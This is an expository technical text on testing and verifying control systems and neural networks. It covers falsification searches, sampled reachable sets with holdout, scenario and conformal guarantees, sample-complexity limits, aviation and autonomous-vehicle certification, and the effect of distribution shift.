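Controllers show the same pattern. In the 2026 competition, no tool could break a requirement that a steam condenser's pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al.) reported that the tool FReaK had broken this requirement in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average, while every other tool that tried it failed. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so someone who saw only that year's results might wrongly conclude that the condenser always met the requirement. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) likewise reports that a new method broke requirements for an F-16 autopilot and an engine's fuel control that most earlier competitors had failed to break.

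### Why search is still worth doing

Search works on systems too large or complicated for a proof. It needs a way to run the system, but not equations for it. Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see or set directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how they instead had the search choose the starting values of the simulator's random-number generators. The same values always produce the same run, so the search can return to a promising point and try a different continuation.

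Search also shows engineers what to repair. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same climb rate to follow. They closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The problem comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were already working on it. Lee and colleagues' results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

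*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between testing it in simulation and changing it. Search also complements proof, because a failed proof rarely shows whether the system or the proof method is at fault, while a counterexample shows that the system is.

### When a failed search is informative

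A failed search is more informative if the same search finds deliberately planted faults. For example, the gradient searches that missed every counterexample planted in SoundnessBench provide only weak evidence of safety when they find nothing in another network.

Jung and Szyller plant test cases in the training data. They take images that a network does not separate well from another class, relabel them as that class, and train a new network on the resulting data. They then search for a small change to each planted image that restores its original label. For a network trained to resist attacks, with 1% of its training images relabeled, an ordinary search changed the answer for 36.82% of normal images. The search for the original label succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel.

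Jung and Szyller conclude that ordinary tests miss serious weaknesses. This conclusion seems too strong, because they chose images near the boundary between two classes and gave them wrong labels, so one would expect a high success rate. The planted images are also an imperfect test of the search, because nobody knows whether a suitable change exists for the 8.9% where the search failed.

The length of the search and the inputs it could try also matter. Jung and Szyller's search took 20 steps from a single starting point, far fewer than Murray's. In the competition, random search found a violation of the requirement to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds in only one of ten attempts when the inputs varied smoothly. When the inputs changed in steps, it found one in every attempt, after about 20 simulations on average. A failed search with smooth inputs would therefore have been weak evidence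 that the requirement holds when a driver moves the pedals abruptly.

Some tools are meant to turn a failed search into a statistical bound. Part-X, a second method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates what share of the possible inputs violate a requirement. Its estimates can be badly wrong. For the requirement to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds, with inputs that change in steps, both ends of its 95% confidence interval were zero. Yet random search found a violation about once in 74 simulations, which suggests a share of roughly 1%. Part-X itself found violations in all ten attempts. It relies on a statistical model of the margin, which may fit gear changes poorly.

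Purely random search supports a simpler calculation. It found no violation of the car's speed limit in 15,000 simulations, so at 95% confidence fewer than 0.02% of the inputs it draws from break the limit. This bound holds for random pedal movements, but it would be a poor guide to real driving, because a driver can break the limit just by holding the accelerator down.

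## What does a reachable set estimated from samples guarantee?

Counting runs gave the bound on how often random pedal movements break the speed limit, and it can also test a whole set of states. Engineers fit a set to the states that the system reached in simulated or recorded runs, then calculate how often a new run is likely to end outside it.

### Fitting the set

Engineers first choose a probability distribution for the starting states and the disturbances. Each run draws a starting state and disturbances from this distribution and ends in a final state. They then pick a family of shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and find the smallest member that contains the observed final states. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) also fit shapes made by adding up a few bell-shaped functions and keeping the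 states where the sum exceeds a threshold. The same approach works for a single neural network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes how to fit a box to a network's outputs on sampled inputs.

A fitted set may omit states the system can reach, so it isn't an enclosure. It may also contain states the system can't reach. It can still have a coverage guarantee, which involves two small numbers, ε and β. With confidence 1 − β, a new run drawn in the same way as the samples ends outside the set with probability at most ε. The number β is the risk that the sampled runs were unrepresentative and made ε too low.

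*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three ways to obtain such a guarantee: the holdout method, scenario optimisation and conformal prediction.

### The holdout method

In the holdout method, the engineers fix the set, make M fresh runs and count the number k that escape from it. If the true escape probability were e, the chance of seeing k or fewer escapes would be

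C(M, 0)(1 − e)ᴹ + C(M, 1)e(1 − e)ᴹ⁻¹ + … + C(M, k)eᵏ(1 − e)ᴹ⁻ᵏ.

The bound ε is the largest escape probability for which the chance of seeing as few escapes as the sample contained is at least β.

If no run escapes, only the first term remains, and ε = 1 − β^(1/M), which is slightly less than ln(1/β)/M. For 3,000 fresh runs with no escape and β = 0.001, ε ≈ ln(1,000)/3,000 ≈ 0.0023. So with 99.9% confidence, at most about one new run in 435 will end outside the set.

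The bound is still useful after a few escapes. One escape in 3,000 runs raises ε to about 0.0031, and ten raise it to about 0.0080. With no escapes, reducing β a millionfold, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, only triples ε, to 0.0069. But making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. As with the sample sizes for fault injection, the size of the system doesn't appear in the formula.

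The test runs must be fresh because the set was built to contain the runs used to fit it. When the number of runs is limited, engineers therefore have to divide them between fitting and testing. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues tried several ways to divide 3,000 simulations of the Duffing oscillator, a simple system that can move chaotically. They used β = 10⁻⁹.

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | ε |
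|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 0.214 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 |

A set fitted to only ten runs is too small, and most new runs escape it. If only ten runs are used for testing, the set may be very good, but we can't confirm it, because even with no escapes, ten runs give ε = 0.874 at this level of confidence.

### Scenario optimisation

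Scenario optimisation can use the same runs to fit the set and to obtain the guarantee, because a simple shape depends on only a few of the runs. Suppose engineers simulate the car in its lane 3,000 times and take the interval from the leftmost final position to the rightmost. Removing any run other than the two that set these endpoints would leave the interval unchanged, so the other 2,998 runs serve as a kind of test.

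For a shape with d adjustable numbers and a convex fitting problem, the guarantee holds if

C(N, 0)(1 − ε)ᴺ + C(N, 1)ε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … + C(N, d − 1)εᵈ⁻¹(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ⁺¹ ≤ β,

where N is the number of runs. An interval has two adjustable numbers, its ends. With 3,000 runs and β = 0.001, ε is about 0.0031, the same as in a holdout test with one escape. More flexible shapes have weaker guarantees. In 12 dimensions, a box has 24 adjustable numbers and an ellipsoid has 90, which raises ε to about 0.014 and 0.041. *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses a simpler but looser rule, ε = (2/N)(ln(1/β) + d), which gives 0.0059 for the interval.

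Engineers can also discard some extreme runs to get a smaller set. If they discard k runs, the sum continues up to the term with k + d − 1 escapes, and they multiply it by C(k + d − 1, k) to allow for having chosen which runs to drop. Discarding ten runs in the car example raises ε from 0.0031 to about 0.0098. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, use a version without this factor, which applies if engineers remove runs in batches, each made up of the runs that determine the current set. For the car, dropping the leftmost and rightmost runs together five times gives an ε of about 0.0085.

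If the fitting problem isn't convex, the number of runs that determine the set may not be known in advance. The "wait-and-judge" method counts them afterwards by refitting the set without each run in turn. In tests by Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues on the Duffing oscillator, this took 22 minutes and gave ε = 0.035. The holdout method took at most 15 seconds and gave 0.018 with the best split of the same number of runs between fitting and testing. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, wait-and-judge took five and a half hours and gave 0.051, while the holdout method took less than a minute and gave 0.019.

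### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction resizes an existing set. It needs a score that measures how far out a state is, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

1. Choose an error rate α.
2. Make K new runs, called calibration runs, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. The new set contains every state whose score is no higher than this.

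With 3,000 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the limit is the 2,971st score, which leaves 29 runs outside. The method works because a new run's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 3,001 scores. The chance that it ranks above the limit is 30 in 3,001, or just under 1%.

This 1% is an average over all the batches of calibration runs the engineers might have drawn. The escape probability for their particular batch may be higher. To hold with a stated confidence, the bound has to allow for this variation, and for β = 0.001 it rises from 1% to about 1.65%.

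Conformal prediction is closely related to scenario optimisation, because discarding the k highest scores and using the highest remaining one as the limit is a scenario problem with one adjustable number. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak show that the two methods produce the same set if they discard the same number of runs. O'Sullivan and colleagues had already shown how to derive the average guarantee of each method from the theory of the other. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends this link to more general design methods that discard samples, but describes the extension's value as mainly interpretive.

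The methods can discard very different numbers of runs. With 1,047 runs and a target of 5%, conformal prediction discards 51, while scenario optimisation with β = 10⁻⁹ discards 6. The conformal set is smaller, but it meets the 5% limit only on average, whereas the scenario set meets it with near certainty. With 72,347 runs, the methods discard 3,616 and 3,231 respectively, and the two sets are almost identical. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak conclude that the holdout method or scenario optimisation is usually the better choice for reachable sets.

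### A mistake about the order of steps

In conformal prediction, engineers have to choose the error rate α before they see the calibration runs. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead chose it afterwards. They used neural networks to learn sets of safe starting states, for example for three vehicles that must not collide, then simulated runs from these sets and set α based on the number of unsafe runs.

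Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, explain why a conformal guarantee about predictions is not a valid bound on the share of unsafe runs. Suppose there are two calibration runs, and the method predicts that the next run will be "safe" unless both were unsafe, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe", which is always right. The conformal theorem guarantees that at least 4% of the time, the method will make a prediction that has at least an 80% chance of being right. We can't conclude from this, with 4% confidence, that at most 20% of runs are unsafe, because the prediction "safe or unsafe" is right even if every run is unsafe.

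But if the true figure is 30%, both calibration runs are unsafe 9% of the time, and the uninformative prediction "safe or unsafe" then satisfies the theorem. Whenever the method predicts "safe", the claim that at most 20% of runs are unsafe is false. The confidence of 4% is very low because there are only two runs, but the same reasoning also fails with more runs.

The mistake affects Lin and Bansal's conformal argument more than their numbers. Their final formula is the same as the holdout formula, which allows engineers to count the escapes afterwards as long as they fixed the set beforehand. Coppola and Mazo recommend this type of calculation. Lin and Bansal's main practical finding, that tolerating a few unsafe runs can make the certified set much larger, also holds. For the three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the set by about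 45%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak fix the conformal argument by making it hold for every possible number of escapes at once. With K runs there are K + 1 possibilities, so they replace β with β/(K + 1), which loosens the bound. Over 50 trials with 1,500 runs each, ε averaged 0.0280, compared with 0.0226 for the holdout method. With 15,000 runs, the averages were 0.0084 and 0.0073.

### Recorded runs

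All three methods assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future runs, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with real equipment. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) fits sets to 261 samples from three recorded hardware runs and tests them on a fourth run. For targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, the sets contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the test points.

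The paper reports that the guarantee held on real data, but the last figure is below its target. The shortfall may be due to chance, since these percentages would be consistent with one or two escapes among about 55 points. Successive points in the same run were recorded a tenth of a second apart and aren't independent, so the test contains less information than its size suggests. Estimates based on a single run were too optimistic because they missed the variation between runs.

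### Covering probability is not covering the set

Even a correct coverage guarantee does not limit how far outside the set the escaping runs can go. Suppose one starting position in 2,000 puts the car's wheels on ice, and the car then slides to a distance of 10 from the centre. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 test runs include no such start. In that case the engineers would report the interval [−2, 2] with ε = 0.0023. They would be right, because the true escape probability is only 0.0005, but the car can still end up 8 outside the interval.

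The Hausdorff distance detects this kind of error. It is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other, so here it is at least 8. An estimate with a small Hausdorff distance to the true set can't miss a remote region, however rarely the system goes there.

It might seem that smooth behaviour would prevent such surprises. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues calculate how much it helps. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a function measures how badly a run from each state violates the specification. The function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and it is positive, meaning unsafe, on at most a share ε of the ball. The worst violation can still be as large as

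L × ε^(1/n).

The worst possible violation grows with dimension because, in n dimensions, a ball with s times the radius of a larger ball fills only a share sⁿ of its volume. For ε = 0.0023, the worst violation can be up to 0.048L in two dimensions and 0.60L in twelve. In twelve dimensions, an unsafe region can have 60% of the starting set's radius and still contain only 0.23% of its volume.

Guaranteeing that no violation exceeds γ would take roughly (L/γ)ⁿ runs. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues argue that this is rarely worth the effort, since someone who knows L often knows enough to compute an ordinary enclosure.

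### Guarantees about distance

Some sampling methods do control the distance. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, take the convex hull of the sampled outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and pad it by a distance p on every side. They assume that outputs change at most L times as fast as inputs, and that the outermost outputs come from inputs on the edge of the input set. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set with a probability of at least

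1 − D(1 − q)ᴺ.

Here D is the number of balls of radius p/(2L) needed to cover the edge of the input set, and q is the smallest probability of sampling an input within p/(2L) of any given point on that edge. The result encloses the reachable set except with a small, known probability. But a convex hull fills in holes and joins separate parts, so it can be much larger than the reachable set.

In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many samples it takes to recover the reachable set itself. They consider systems that follow a fixed law of motion for a time T, and they make three assumptions.

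- The starting set has no thin parts. Roughly, every point in it belongs to a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set. The set as a whole has the same volume as a ball of radius R.
- The dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, so the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Two runs that start a distance s apart are then at most e^(LT) × s apart at time T.
- The sampling density is never less than a fraction ρ of what uniform sampling would give.

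The third assumption matters even when samples can fall anywhere in the set. In one test, Liu and colleagues sampled a disk up to a million times to estimate a reachable set about 5.4 long and 2 wide. With uniform sampling, the Hausdorff error averaged 0.007 at a million samples. When the sampling density faded to zero at the disk's edge, the error was 0.06 or 0.18, depending on how quickly the density faded.

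### How many samples are enough?

Let r be the required accuracy, n the number of state variables and δ the acceptable probability of failure. Liu and colleagues derive their upper bound as follows.

1. Take any point in the starting set. Because the set has no thin parts, a ball of radius s around this point shares at least the volume of a ball of radius s/2 with the set. A random start therefore lands in it with a probability of at least ρ(s/(2R))ⁿ.
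2. The dynamics stretch distances by at most e^(LT). So every run that starts within e^(−LT) × r/2 of some state ends within r/2 of that state's endpoint.
3. Cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2. At most (8e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ balls are needed, and by the first two steps each sample lands in a given ball with a probability of at least ρ(r/(4e^(LT)R))ⁿ.
4. Make enough runs that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a sample. Every reachable state is then within r of a sample.

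This works if the number of samples N is at least

(1/ρ) × (4e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ × [n ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/δ)].

Drawing a ball of radius r around every sample then gives a set that contains all the reachable states and extends at most r beyond them. For estimates with other shapes, engineers have to bound that distance separately.

### Why no method can avoid the growth

Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If N is less than

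½ × (e^(LT)R/(2r))ⁿ × ln(1/(2δ)),

then for every method of estimating the set from independent samples, there is a system that meets the assumptions and on which the method misses the accuracy r with a probability of more than δ. The number of samples needed in the worst case is therefore at least of order (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ. This grows exponentially with both the number of state variables and the length of the run.

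The proof uses two nearly identical starting sets. Each is a large ball with a small hole, but the holes are in different places. The dynamics expand everything equally, so that each hole ends up with a radius slightly more than 2r. The two reachable sets are then more than 2r apart in Hausdorff distance, so no estimate can be within r of both. The samples are consistent with both sets until a sample lands where the other set has its hole. In many dimensions the hole has almost none of the ball's volume, so this takes an enormous number of samples.

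The table shows both bounds for LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, with uniform sampling. Setting r₀ = 2r meets the conditions of both theorems.

| State variables | Lower bound on samples | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion |
| 8 | 1.3 billion | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

Running even the lower bound on the number of simulations for 12 variables, as in the quadrotor benchmark, would take almost a year and a half at a million simulations per second. By contrast, 3,000 runs that all stay inside the estimated set give ε = 0.0023 for any number of variables.

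Liu and colleagues describe their two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true when the number of variables, n, is fixed. But the ratio between the bounds grows at least as fast as 8ⁿ, so they leave the actual number very uncertain for large systems.

The lower bound also describes the worst system in a broad class, and Liu and colleagues stress that a particular system may need far fewer samples. The factor e^(LT) can be especially pessimistic. For the earlier car, which continuously steers towards the centre at three times its distance from it per second, L = 3, so the bound allows the distance between two such cars to grow 20-fold in one second, when it actually shrinks to a twentieth. The number of samples a particular system needs depends on the probability that a sample lands in the least likely neighbourhood of radius r in its reachable set. If that probability is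 one in a million, finding the neighbourhood takes about a million samples.

The hard case in the proof also involves small holes. An engineer who needs only an enclosure can fill them in, but this risks a false alarm if an obstacle lies in one.

### Choosing samples adversarially

Liu and colleagues tested whether a targeted search for new samples helps. Their method, adversarial sampling, calculates the centre and spread of the endpoints found so far, then shifts the starting states in the direction that moves their endpoints further out. It adds the new endpoints to the collection and repeats.

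They compared this with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds two state variables, an angle and a speed. For both methods they took the convex hull of the endpoints and measured how fast the Hausdorff error fell as the number of samples grew, up to 3,000. The fitted rates imply that halving the error would require this many times more samples:

| Links | State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
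|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 65 | 23 |

The worst-case theory implies factors of 16, 64 and 256, so the arms are easier than the hardest systems the theory covers. The error also grew slowly with the length of the run, because the arm's controller limits how far the runs spread apart.

With 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% for the three arms. With only three samples, it slightly increased the error for the two larger arms, probably because the search concentrated on a few extreme directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling, but in these experiments it also improved the fitted rates. Those rates still got worse as each added link raised the dimension.

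The lower bound doesn't explain this result because it covers only independent samples, and in adversarial sampling each new sample depends on the earlier ones. The evidence that the growth persists is experimental and comes from systems with at most eight state variables. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues cite a related classical result about finding the maximum of a function to within γ, knowing only that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. In the worst case, every algorithm needs about (L/γ)ⁿ evaluations, even if it uses earlier results to choose each point.

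Liu and colleagues' theorems also don't cover disturbances that change during a run, such as the gusts acting on the car in its lane. With such disturbances, the endpoints depend on how the engineers sample whole sequences of gusts, and the probability of a sample reaching an important region may be tiny. Knowing more about the system can help. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) shows that for some systems, engineers can sample points on a sphere with one dimension fewer than the state instead of sampling from all possible disturbance signals. This method estimates only the convex hull of the reachable set, and the estimate's accuracy still falls as the number of uncertain variables grows.

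## When is sampling acceptable, and how does the guarantee weaken?

The guarantee for a sampled set covers only how often the system leaves the set under the test conditions. The set is therefore useful only to people who will run the system under similar conditions and can tolerate an occasional escape.

### What has to be true

The holdout, scenario and conformal methods all assume independent runs from a single distribution, so the disturbances must be drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary, who would pick the worst ones. The tests must also resemble real use, including how often each kind of disturbance occurs.

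Sampling also requires someone to accept a failure rate above zero. In the earlier example, 3,000 runs without an escape gave ε = 0.0023 at 99.9% confidence. If a function may fail only once in a billion uses, the same confidence takes about 6.9 billion runs without an escape. A rate of 0.0023 may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that stops and calls for help when it leaves its set, but not for an aircraft's flight controls.

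If it matters how far an escaping run goes, sampling should be used on systems that have few state variables and behave smoothly. Liu and colleagues simulated a system in which x grows at a rate of x², so nearby runs separate faster and faster. Two runs that start at 0.50 and 0.51 reach 10 and about 16.5 after 1.9 units of time. The gap between them has grown from 0.01 to more than 6, and the sampled set may miss the states in between. In the simulations, the error grew faster than exponentially with the length of the run.

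Finally, people need a way to notice when the system leaves the set or is about to. For the car in its lane, a position sensor and a limit are enough. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the next part of the run, puts a margin of error around the prediction, and finds the worst outcome within that margin. If this outcome would violate the specification, a safety override takes control.

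### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have to decide how much test evidence can replace a proof. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as of 2025. Engineers often measure how thoroughly they have tested software by the share of its code that the tests exercise. This measure is useless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%.

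EASA instead asks for tests on independent data that reflect the operating conditions, and for "quantifiable generalization bounds", numerical limits on how much worse the network may do on new data. Applicants typically support these bounds with extensive testing and some theoretical analysis. EASA is still exploring formal analysis of neural networks, among other methods, and does not require proof.

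In return, EASA restricts what the networks may do. Aviation ranks functions by the harm their failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). For now, EASA accepts no machine learning at levels A and B, and at the other levels it accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples. A change to the hardware or software that runs the network requires a new assessment.

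The FAA started with one low-risk case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it, which put the network at level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions and training data and supplied test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its existing rules. The FAA also expects applicants to state the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to changes in the input, and to show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no fixed failure rate that would satisfy either agency.

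The detailed rules are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. An international working group is writing ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026 and report that it would cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

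### What vehicle regulators accept

Regulators of self-driving vehicles also rely on evidence other than proof, even though these vehicles can cause fatal accidents. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations call for a safety case from manufacturers, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence can come from test tracks, public roads and simulation, and the draft regulations set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

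According to a report of the forum's March 2026 session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The EU's regulation on automated driving, available on EUR-Lex, also combines tests with manufacturer documentation, and it sets criteria for judging simulator results.

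A sampled bound is one piece of evidence in such a safety case. The manufacturer would still have to argue that the simulated runs resemble real traffic, and monitoring in service may show regulators whether the resemblance holds.

### Repeated use

The bound ε applies to one run, but most systems run many times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0023, this gives:

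| Number of uses | Highest chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% |
| 10 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

The true chance may be much lower than these limits. In the earlier example, the car escaped only if it started on a patch of ice, which happened once in 2,000 runs. Even so, the chance of starting on the ice at least once in 1,000 uses is 39%.

Keeping the chance of any escape in 1,000 uses below 1% requires an ε of about 0.00001. At 99.9% confidence, this takes about 687,000 test runs without an escape instead of 3,000.

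Real uses may not be independent, since the same storm or worn tyre can affect many in a row. If each use has an escape probability of exactly 0.0023, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 uses can be anywhere from 0.23%, if all the escapes happen together, to 100%. Engineers can avoid this problem by treating 1,000 uses in a row as one long test run, which fails if the system leaves the set at any point. They need 688 of these runs without a failure, which is about the same amount of simulation. The uses within a run can depend on one another, as long as the runs themselves are independent.

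Pantazis and Chong (2026) do this on a smaller scale in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*. They estimate one set for each moment of a 25-step run and count the run as an escape if its state is ever outside the set for that moment.

Repeated use also lets operators check the bound in service. With ε = 0.0023, escapes should average at most 2.3 per 1,000 uses. If the bound holds and the uses are independent, the probability of seven or more escapes in 1,000 uses is below 1%, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that conditions have changed or that the original bound was wrong.

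### Changed conditions

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An escape is one such event, so if the distance between the test and use distributions is at most ρ, the escape probability in use is at most ε + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of ρ also weakens the conformal prediction guarantee by at most ρ.

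Suppose engineers test the car only in clear weather, but 5% of its real trips take place in fog. The distance between the test and real distributions is then at most 0.05, and the bound rises from 0.0023 to about 0.052, which is 23 times as high. The car could actually leave the set that often if it does so on every foggy trip. When ε is small, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on how well the tests match real use, and another million clear-weather tests would barely lower the bound.

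The distance can also be large when the change is harmless. Suppose each push of the wind is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 in the tests, but from −1.1 to 1.1 in use. The total variation distance is 0.09 for a single push but 0.61 for a run of ten, because 61% of the new runs contain at least one push outside the tested range. The resulting bound on the escape probability is useless, although the stronger wind moves the car at most 10% further from the centre.

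It helps to measure the shift in the quantity that matters instead of in the whole run. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that calculating a score from each run can never increase the distance between two distributions. If the score is the car's final distance from the centre, a shift that is large over ten pushes may be small in this one number.

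### What it costs to allow for a shift

Conformal prediction can allow for a shift between calibration and test data by setting its limit at a higher score. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. They took one recorded flight and added random noise to the altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. A neural network predicted the last five altitudes of each flight, and they wanted a lower limit on the aircraft's safety margin that would hold at least 80% of the time. They put the total variation distance between the calibration and test scores at no more than 0.142. In 50 repetitions, only the method that allowed for the shift achieved the intended 80%.

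There were 2,000 calibration runs, so ordinary conformal prediction would use the 1,601st score as its limit. To allow for a shift of 0.142, the formula moves the limit up to the 1,885th score. How much this raises the limit depends on how far apart the high scores are. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the limit would rise from 0.84 to 1.58 standard deviations above the average, so the allowance for error would nearly double.

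The penalty for a shift rises steeply as the shift approaches the acceptable failure rate. A shift of 0.142 could by itself cause failures in 14.2% of runs, so no amount of calibration data can guarantee a lower rate. For a lower target rate, the formula requires a score higher than any in the calibration data, so the method returns an infinite limit.

All of this depends on knowing how large the shift is. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know this exactly and may have to treat it as a setting that controls how cautious the method is. Estimating the shift requires runs from actual use, and engineers who have plenty of those might do better to test the set on them directly.

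Other methods differ in how they describe the shift. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) builds a flowpipe from simulated runs, then enlarges it with a box that covers the prediction errors on real runs with a stated probability. *When Environments Shift* (2026) compares measures like total variation with the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move a little and a small share of scores to move by any amount.

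Pantazis and Chong use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the runs of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It suits small physical changes. In the wind example, multiplying every push by 1.1 moves each final position by a tenth of its distance from the centre, which averages less than 0.07.

They first build a set that still contains the sampled runs after each has moved by up to R in any direction. If real use shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of μ, the escape probability is at most

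ε + μ/R,

where ε bounds the share of test runs that some move of up to R could take out of the set. The second term is there because the runs move by μ on average, so at most a share μ/R of them can move by more than R.

A ball's radius has to grow by R to cover the same runs. For example, an interval of [−2, 2] with R = 0.2 becomes [−2.2, 2.2], which is 10% wider. In 12 dimensions, a 10% larger radius gives more than three times the volume. Pantazis and Chong also let the user leave some sampled runs outside the set to make it smaller, but this raises ε.

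In the test of a shifted distribution, the random quantities had standard deviations about 5% larger than in the samples and slightly different averages. The share of runs that escaped stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes. But even this mild shift has a μ of up to 0.0243, which would add 0.81 to the bound if R were 0.03, as in the other experiment. Limiting the addition to 0.05 would require an R of about 0.49, which is large for a system whose starting states in that experiment lay within 0.6 of zero. The method therefore seems most useful when the shift is very small or the set can be made much larger.

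### An opponent who picks the case

A guarantee that allows for a moderate shift in starting positions does not cover an opponent who can choose them freely. Such an opponent can put the car on ice every time, which raises the escape probability from 0.0005 to 1. The total variation distance between random starts and this one is almost 1, so the bound ε + ρ can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative because no probability is greater than 1.

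The ice's rarity gives little protection against an opponent with a simulator. In 10,000 random runs, the opponent has a more than 99% chance of finding the ice at least once, and can then reuse what they found.

Some guarantees cover a limited opponent. In Pantazis and Chong's method, the run is drawn at random, and the opponent can then alter it by up to R. The bound depends on how many of the sampled runs the opponent could push to the edge of the set or beyond. This might describe an opponent who can slightly disturb a vehicle's motion, but not one who chooses where the vehicle starts.

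Zhao and colleagues treat a hostile drone in a swarm as a shift of bounded size. Their guarantee holds as long as the drone's behaviour keeps the shift within that bound, but the drone's operator is free to exceed it. When an opponent can choose any disturbance within a known range, an enclosure is safer because it covers every sequence of disturbances in that range, however unlikely.

### Bounds that stretch and bounds that break

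Many guarantees, proved or sampled, also leave open what happens outside S, or when the wind pushes the car harder than assumed.

For the car with x' = 0.5x + w, a different kind of bound covers both cases. After k steps,

distance from centre ≤ 0.5ᵏ × starting distance + 2 × strongest push.

The first term, the effect of the starting point, fades over time. The second is proportional to the wind, so if the wind is 10% stronger than expected, the long-run limit rises by 10%, from 2 to 2.2. A single strong gust does only temporary harm. If a push of 3 hits a car at 2, the car moves to 4, but as long as later pushes stay within 1, it will be within 3 after the next step, then within 2.5 and 2.25.

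Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if it has a bound of this form, with one term that depends on the starting state and fades to zero over time, and another that depends only on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero as that disturbance does. The second term is proportional to the largest disturbance here, but the definition doesn't require that.

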